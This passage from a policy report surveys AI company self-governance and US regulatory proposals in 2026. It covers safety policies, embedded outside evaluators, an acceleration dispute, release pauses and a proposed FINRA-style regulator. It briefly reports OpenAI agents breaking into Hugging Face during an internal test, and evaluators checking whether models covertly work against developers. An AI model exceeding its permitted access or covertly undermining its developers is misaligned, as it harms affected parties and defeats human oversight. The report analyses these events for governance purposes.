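This legal risk gives companies a reason to promise less. Microsoft and Amazon avoided the risk by not signing. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to confirm that they match what the companies tell Congress and regulators. The advice is sensible for each company, but if they all follow it, future pledges may contain more words like "aim" and fewer dates.

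Congress may scrutinize the accord before any court does. Democrats won both chambers in November, and WilmerHale expects lawmakers to look more closely at how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. The new majorities take over in January, when the companies are supposed to have their standards in place. A committee could then demand the auditors' contracts and any reports, which the accord lets the companies keep private.

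## Company self-governance: safety policies, boards and invited evaluators

No US agency has to approve a frontier model, so the company that built it usually decides when it is safe enough to release. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a policy for that decision and given people outside ordinary management some power over it. Since the fall of 2026, both have also invited outside evaluators to work inside the company. These controls have produced some real safeguards, but the companies can rewrite most of them, and very few outsiders could go to court to block the changes.

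### How a safety policy works

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model reached a *capability threshold*, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

It is hard to tell when a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. A laboratory trial gives better evidence, but the company has a more powerful model by the time the trial ends. In May 2025 Anthropic's policy led it to turn on stricter safeguards for some models without waiting for someone to get hurt. These included classifiers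 that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version sets two thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For self-improvement, High means roughly that the model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. An August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 covered two models, and OpenAI judged that neither had reached High for self-improvement. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment because they would need to see how much work the models do inside the company.

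At both companies, the executives who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold are also responsible for the company's revenue. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force until February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and management decides, though a board committee can overrule management.

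The companies can also change the thresholds. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automating AI research. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

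Some revisions improve a policy. An April 2026 update, for example, clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to the models' abilities rather than researchers' productivity. But outsiders often can't tell whether a revision corrects a policy or weakens it for the company's convenience.

California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general penalize a large developer that breaks its published safety framework. However, Anthropic still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and it complies with SB 53 through documents that include a separate, less well-known Frontier Compliance Framework. The attorney general would probably have an easier case if Anthropic broke the compliance framework than if it broke the scaling policy.

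### Boards, trusts and shareholders

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation* under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law gives directors a lot of discretion in how they balance these interests, and someone injured by the company's model can't sue them for doing it badly.

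Only shareholders can sue Anthropic on the ground that its directors gave too little weight to humanity's interests, and while the company is private, they need at least 2% of its shares to do so. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, that stake was worth $7.6 billion. If the company were listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million would be enough, so going public would make it far easier to sue. Still, most people who buy the stock will care more about its price than about how directors weigh humanity's interests.

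Anthropic has an additional control, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers, according to the policy's public log (Anthropic, 2026). But under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company and some long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but customers and the public can't.

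The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure after it made commitments to them. Under those commitments, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require new safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. On safety questions, the business's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its profits.

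This is stronger on paper than Anthropic's trust, because two public officials can enforce the undertakings and neither needs to own a share. It has weak points too. The undertakings set no safety test that a model must pass, and when OpenAI restructured, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business they were supposed to supervise. (The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not.)

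Legal power over a company may also be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A safety committee that wanted to stop a major launch could face similar pressure from employees and investors.

Under Delaware court decisions since the *Caremark* case in 1996, directors of both companies must also make a good-faith effort to learn about serious problems and must not knowingly ignore warnings. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no system for hearing about food safety, the most important risk in its business. Boeing's directors settled a similar case over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5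 million in 2021.

Losing control of its models could be a comparable risk for a frontier developer. If nobody told OpenAI's directors about the safety warnings that executives reportedly dismissed, for example, a court might ask whether the board had any way of hearing them. Directors are usually less likely to be held liable for making a poor decision after hearing warnings than for never arranging to hear them.

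Shareholders rarely win these cases against directors because they must prove bad faith, and any money goes to the company instead of the victims. Courts are also more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring violations of law than for taking lawful business risks. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its published framework may now be breaking the law, which could make it harder for directors to treat the framework as an internal matter.

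### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that omits this commitment.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It said its thresholds had proved ambiguous, which weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act, and that federal policy had shifted toward competition and growth. It also thought it couldn't meet the hardest requirements alone, and cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing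 ahead". Firstpost quotes the company blaming "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

There is a decent argument for this. If a careful developer stops and less careful ones continue, the public may get more dangerous models and lose the careful developer's influence. A company that knows it can't keep a promise should also say so early. But competition was the most predictable obstacle to a pause when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the business.

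The change looked worse because, two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an important threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. That last view goes too far, given the safeguards of May 2025. A fairer conclusion is that a voluntary policy can lead a company to adopt safeguards when the burden is manageable, but is unlikely to make it stop when its competitors don't.

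The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It includes a published roadmap of safety goals, which the company calls "nonbinding", and Anthropic grades its own progress. The company must also publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. *TIME* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its own executives would make both judgments. After questions from readers, the company clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but this gave outsiders no assurance that it would.

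### METR staff inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals little about whether the company monitors it properly or how staff respond to an alarm. To assess those, evaluators need to be inside the company while the work is going on.

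In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that staff from METR had begun working under these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require the evaluators to redact certain sensitive information but can't veto their reports.

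Anthropic made a real concession by giving up its veto. For an earlier review of the August Risk Report, it had the right to block publication entirely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and add that the company redacted nothing. They call the review "relatively lightweight" because they had only the company's internal report to work from.

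The bank comparison still makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't send its federal examiners home for writing a critical report. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR needs developers' cooperation to study unreleased models.

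He probably underrates what an evaluator can do without authority. METR can't order a company to make changes, but it can publicly disagree with one that knows far more than anyone else about its own models. It first did so in May 2026, when it published a review (METR, 2026) finding that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A more serious disagreement followed in November.

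### The dispute over acceleration

Anthropic's policy treats AI that speeds up AI research as a danger in itself, because safeguards and laws may not keep up with models that improve much faster. Its threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but estimated that the gain was below the threshold. Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version, which Brinsa (2026) quotes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

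METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report. From figures in the private version, it calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the models Anthropic had by mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

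A larger assessment came out the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

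These estimates are uncertain. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Its main measure, an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9 for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers go faster.

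That is a good reason for secrecy, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would add to the danger METR was measuring. Secrecy also protects the company's trade secrets. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. A government examiner could have read all the material without revealing it to competitors.

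On November 10, five days after METR published its reports, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and not on what current models had done. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had gone further, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

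Nobody has shown that METR's review caused the announcement. Anthropic's coming sale of shares to the public may also have contributed, because misleading investors in a securities filing can bring penalties and lawsuits, while misjudging its own threshold usually doesn't. In November, Anthropic acknowledged reaching a threshold that it had told the public in August it hadn't reached. Three months of fast progress may explain some of that change, but METR's reading of the private report suggests that the August wording was too reassuring even then.

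### Two decisions to hold back a model

Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required it to pause if it reached a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards. By November 2026 the company no longer had this general duty, but it paused anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. OpenAI had similarly halted the rollout of a new model on September 28 over safety concerns.

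Both decisions count in the companies' favor, because a delayed model earns nothing and customers can switch to a competitor. They also weaken the claim that no developer will ever slow down alone. But they give the public little assurance for the future, because a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, without passing an outside test. OpenAI's safety committee could make a halt harder to reverse by ordering it under the 2025 undertakings, since management would then need the committee's agreement to resume.

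Pausing a model's general release also addresses only some of the risk. It protects people from the model's mistakes and from misuse of it, but the company may still be able to use the model internally to build the next one. The acceleration threshold concerns this internal use. The Hugging Face break-in likewise began in an internal test. Anthropic has said that rules on releasing dangerous models may need to be paired with measures on the pace of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes the company's plan to publish a policy framework on this.

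### OpenAI's four assessors

On September 12, 2026, Altman also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organizations. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

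| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six staff) | Risks from the company's models and research, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six staff, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can request redactions. Information from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
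| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | OpenAI can request redactions. No results on models used only inside the company |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior during the company's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

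OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

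This last restriction could do the most damage. An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger is an evaluator's best source but is unlikely to speak freely if the company has to know about the conversation. Some control over interviews is reasonable, because staff can reveal trade secrets or repeat rumors. OpenAI could reduce the problem by letting assessors take confidential statements directly to the foundation's safety committee.

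Transluce can already bring disputes over access or redactions to the committee, and will give it a complete, unredacted report. The committee, which has the power to halt a release, will therefore see evidence that the public can't. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, and will publish which of its requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

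OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some former staff are less hopeful. By then, the company had fired three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. The firings don't prove that OpenAI was punishing dissent.

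In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it.

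OpenAI had already barred outside investigators from assessing its response to the summer break-in. METR describes its part as a brief investigation of the agents' "behavior, reasoning and collaboration". Such an investigation can help engineers build better safeguards, but it can't explain why staff let the test continue after an alert on June 27, which is what a director or an attorney general would most want to know. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board examined the remote worker's mistake as well as the car when it investigated the Waymo car that passed a school bus.

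### Grades and a public condemnation

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI development, publishes the *AI Safety Index* to compare the companies on one scale. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected public information and companies' survey answers on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Eight independent experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, including xAI and Meta, got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over future AI.

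The index shows which companies publish little about safety. However, it measures policies and disclosures more than results, and the experts had to rely on what companies revealed. Disclosing an unflattering test may cost a company marks that a more secretive competitor keeps, or it may earn marks for openness. The grades also predate Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment, the Hugging Face break-in and the invited evaluators, so they are a poor guide to how the two companies compared by the end of 2026.

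Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, but on November 18, 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports the central charge, that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision on pausing. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, was among those criticizing Anthropic over the race, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

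Amodei set out the company's side on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the pause. He argues that the danger of AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and is not a fixed probability. When many organizations can build powerful AI, he writes, it matters enormously how carefully they train and test their models, and whether they are willing or required to hold one back.

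The signers could accept all of that and still object to Anthropic's choice. The company's best evidence is that it gave METR access, published a finding that embarrassed it and then stopped releasing new models. Its critics can answer that it was still improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is what they had asked it to stop doing. A release pause can't settle that disagreement unless Anthropic also lets outsiders verify how it uses the unreleased models.

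## Proposals for a national AI regulator

When Anthropic and OpenAI held back models in the fall of 2026, each made the decision itself, because no US body had set a test for the models. Several proposals from that year would create such a body. The best known came in July from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. He wants the AI industry to pay for a supervisor like the one that polices US stockbrokers. Others would set up a federal agency, put government examiners inside AI companies or ban the most powerful systems. None had become law by early December.

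### How FINRA supervises brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. It writes rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, and watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). Its legal basis goes back to a 1938 statute that let brokers' associations register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and discipline their members.

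Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a broker can't avoid its rules by leaving and still stay in business. The SEC must approve most new FINRA rules and can change existing ones. FINRA's examiners inspect firms and can demand records and testimony. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2021, for example, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million for failures including misleading information and service outages.

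The SEC's supervision also helps make the arrangement lawful. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed, not just standards the industry wrote for itself.

### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes a standards body that would test the most capable models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. A model would count as frontier if it scored high enough on benchmarks chosen by the body, whereas California's law uses the amount of computation used in training. The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret tests so that developers couldn't train for them.

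Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whatever country it came from. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis sets no date for making the tests compulsory and leaves open who would decide that they had proved themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called for a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

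The White House could probably start the voluntary version without Congress, but it would lack most of what gives FINRA its power.

| What FINRA has | What an AI body would have without a new law |
|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Members who could decline to join, or leave after a bad result |
| Rules that the SEC approves | Standards that bind only the companies that accept them |
| Examinations, with expulsion for firms that refuse | Whatever access each developer agreed to give |
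| Fines | Only penalties that members had agreed to pay |
| Federal securities laws to enforce | No general federal AI law to enforce |

The industry already has a voluntary group, the Frontier Model Forum, but it lacks "statutory authority, mandatory membership, and government oversight", according to a Lawfare article by Mark Thomas quoted in *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

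A slowdown would be especially hard to arrange without a statute, because competitors who agree to delay their products risk an antitrust suit. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange keep fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC authority to supervise them. An AI body that no government agency supervises probably couldn't use that defense.

The White House was soon reviewing a plan for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Kahn adds that the SEC would have overseen the new body. The SEC's power over such organizations comes from securities law, so Congress would probably have to extend that power before the SEC could approve rules on testing AI.

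### From a federal plan to an industry one

According to Kahn, Sam Altman of OpenAI called Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful". Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Elon Musk of SpaceX called it "a good starting point for discussions". Even David Sacks, who has generally opposed tech regulation, preferred it to having the government regulate frontier AI directly.

This support is understandable. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's best models offline, which Hassabis called "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). A company can plan for a 30-day review much more easily than for an unexpected letter on a Friday evening. The scheme would also start out voluntary, so supporters can praise it without committing to anything.

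In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Constantin (2026) reports in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that by early September the White House was weighing a FINRA-style body against voluntary ratings like those for films. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, summarizing a report by The Information in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

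OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was setting up an AI standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers were still undecided.

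Certification could soon be useful, because the companies in the White House accord are due to hire auditors by December 31. But the certifier may be close to the companies too. According to 李, the planners' list of possible scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation, though the planners may not have approached everyone on it. METR might need certification itself, and the OpenAI Foundation controls one of the companies. Few people understand frontier models well and have never worked with a leading developer, so avoiding every such conflict would be hard.

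The companies haven't settled which developers the body would cover. Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside its first round of assessments. Some people in the industry worry that standards written by three large companies would shut out open-source competitors.

Critics doubt that even the original FINRA works well. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which found "little evidence" that FINRA has policed brokers adequately, even with the SEC overseeing it. They also cite Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who argues that self-regulation can supplement government regulation but can't replace it.

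Kahn gives the example of FINRA, which gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but didn't use it on any firm in the first year, though the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than following the rules. The AI companies' own body would have the same conflict of interest, because the companies would be paying their supervisor, but unlike FINRA it would have no SEC to correct it.

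### A federal agency or federal examiners

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a regulator more like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Under his plan, the agency could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But the power to refuse approval doesn't guarantee a thorough review. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people.

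Ramzanali and Lenhart propose an expert agency with wider responsibilities. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect people's data. They argue that AI products depend on markets that Congress never properly regulated, such as data brokers, search engines and app stores, so rules for a few frontier developers would leave many problems unaddressed. They use the term "regulatory debt" for the government's habit of stretching old laws to cover new technology. The June order that used export controls against Anthropic is a good example. Under their plan, one agency could deal with connected problems, but many more companies would have a reason to oppose it.

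*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned plan from November, proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories publish a hazard scale for AI within six months, similar to those the government already uses for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have required safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to their models and facilities. The plan would also require independent testing of AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could be liable for the harm.

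Unlike the METR staff at Anthropic, these examiners wouldn't need the company's permission. But the plan leaves open whether they could stop a release, and their findings would only help if someone acted on them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its federal supervisors.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One of the most relevant, a bipartisan House bill from July called the FRONTIER Act, would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). That would bring federal law close to Illinois's, but audits and reports don't by themselves keep a dangerous model off the market.

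A bipartisan House draft from June would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

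Opponents in the Senate blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews on September 29, the same day six companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House.

The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for the technology. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the ban would criminalize today's AI. If so, the bill needs a much tighter definition of what it bans. Supporters of a ban can argue that passing a test offers little protection if developers can't control the system.

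### Which cases would have gone differently

| Proposal | Withdrawal of Fable | Hugging Face break-in | Deaths of young chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA-style body, once compulsory | Probably | Unlikely | No |
| FAA-style agency | Probably | Only if it also oversaw internal tests | No |
| Broad expert agency | Probably | Only if it also oversaw internal tests | Possibly |
| Federal examiners inside companies | Probably | Quite possibly | No |
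| FRONTIER Act | Unlikely | Possibly, if an auditor had checked the test environment | No |
| Senate safety reviews | Possibly | Only if they covered internal tests | Unlikely |
| Ban on superintelligence | Only if it covered the model | Only if it covered the models | No |

Any of the reviews might have missed the flaw in Fable's safeguards, but with a published standard, Commerce and Anthropic would have had a test result to argue about.

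OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an oversight body that first sees a model 30 days before release might not have known about the break-in. If staff had shared the alert, an examiner at OpenAI could have asked on June 27 why the test was continuing.

Most of the proposals address catastrophes, so they would not have helped the teenagers who died after confiding in chatbots. The broad agency might have helped if its testing rules had covered companion apps. It could also have set binding terms for the sale of Character.AI's user data, whereas the attorneys general could only request them. For hiring software and driverless cars, better enforcement of existing rules would probably do more than any of these plans.

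### The case against a new regulator

A regulator can end up protecting the companies it regulates. The Civil Aeronautics Board used to decide which airlines could fly between US states. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the business and granted none. Congress began removing those controls in 1978, and competition increased. A regulator of frontier AI could be even more vulnerable because a few companies employ many of the leading experts. Under Hassabis's plan, those companies would also provide most of the money and help develop the first tests, and they would have a reason to favor tests that suited their own models.

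Regulation also tends to cost a small company proportionally more. If audits, reports and compliance staff cost $5 million a year, they would equal 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Exempting less capable models would protect startups only until they build models too capable to qualify. Open-source developers would have an extra difficulty, because they can't recall or update copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

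Technical rules go out of date quickly. Developers passed President Biden's reporting threshold in under two years, and California's list of reportable incidents was outdated within seven months of taking effect. An agency can usually change a rule faster than a legislature can, but lawsuits can delay the change. Hassabis's quarterly tests are a sensible response, though updating them would take longer if a government agency had to approve every change, as the SEC does with most of FINRA's rules.

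Competition with China makes delay riskier. Kahn reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 nearly equaled the top American models much sooner than many people expected. The United States could keep an untested Chinese model out of its own market, but it couldn't stop other countries or their armed forces from using one. If long reviews let Chinese developers take the lead, the most powerful models could come from companies that no US regulator can inspect. A 30-day review adds little to this risk, since a developer can work on its next model in the meantime, but a long pause that China didn't join would add much more.

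Opponents can also point out that existing law covers a great deal. The Food and Drug Administration understands medical software better than a general AI agency would. California sued OpenAI over the break-in without needing a new AI statute. A new agency could make such cases harder if companies could cite its approval in their defense.

A power to block AI models could also tempt a president to punish a developer whose executives or chatbot had criticized him. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring published reasons for each block and fast court review. A FINRA-style body with a majority of independent board members would also have some protection, because the president wouldn't directly control it.

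These are good reasons not to require a license for every AI product, but much weaker reasons not to let federal examiners watch how a few of the largest developers test their models. That would cost those companies little compared with their revenue, and it needn't delay a release. Existing law doesn't provide this access. No US agency had a routine right to inspect OpenAI's test before its models reached Hugging Face.

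### After the November elections

Democrats won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to WilmerHale's count, which leaves out a few seats. Any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027 expires, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act and the other proposals would have to reintroduce them.

The new Democratic majorities can't pass a law by themselves. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need about five Republicans. President Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so Democrats would need roughly 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate if everyone voted and no Democrat defected. Trump promised in September not to limit AI's development, so he is more likely to sign a bill that requires audits than one that lets an agency block models.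 He might also want limits on state laws in return.

Democrats are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI, strengthen consumer protections and address companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). At least one technology industry group, Chamber of Progress, has also asked the new Congress for federal rules, according to Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026).

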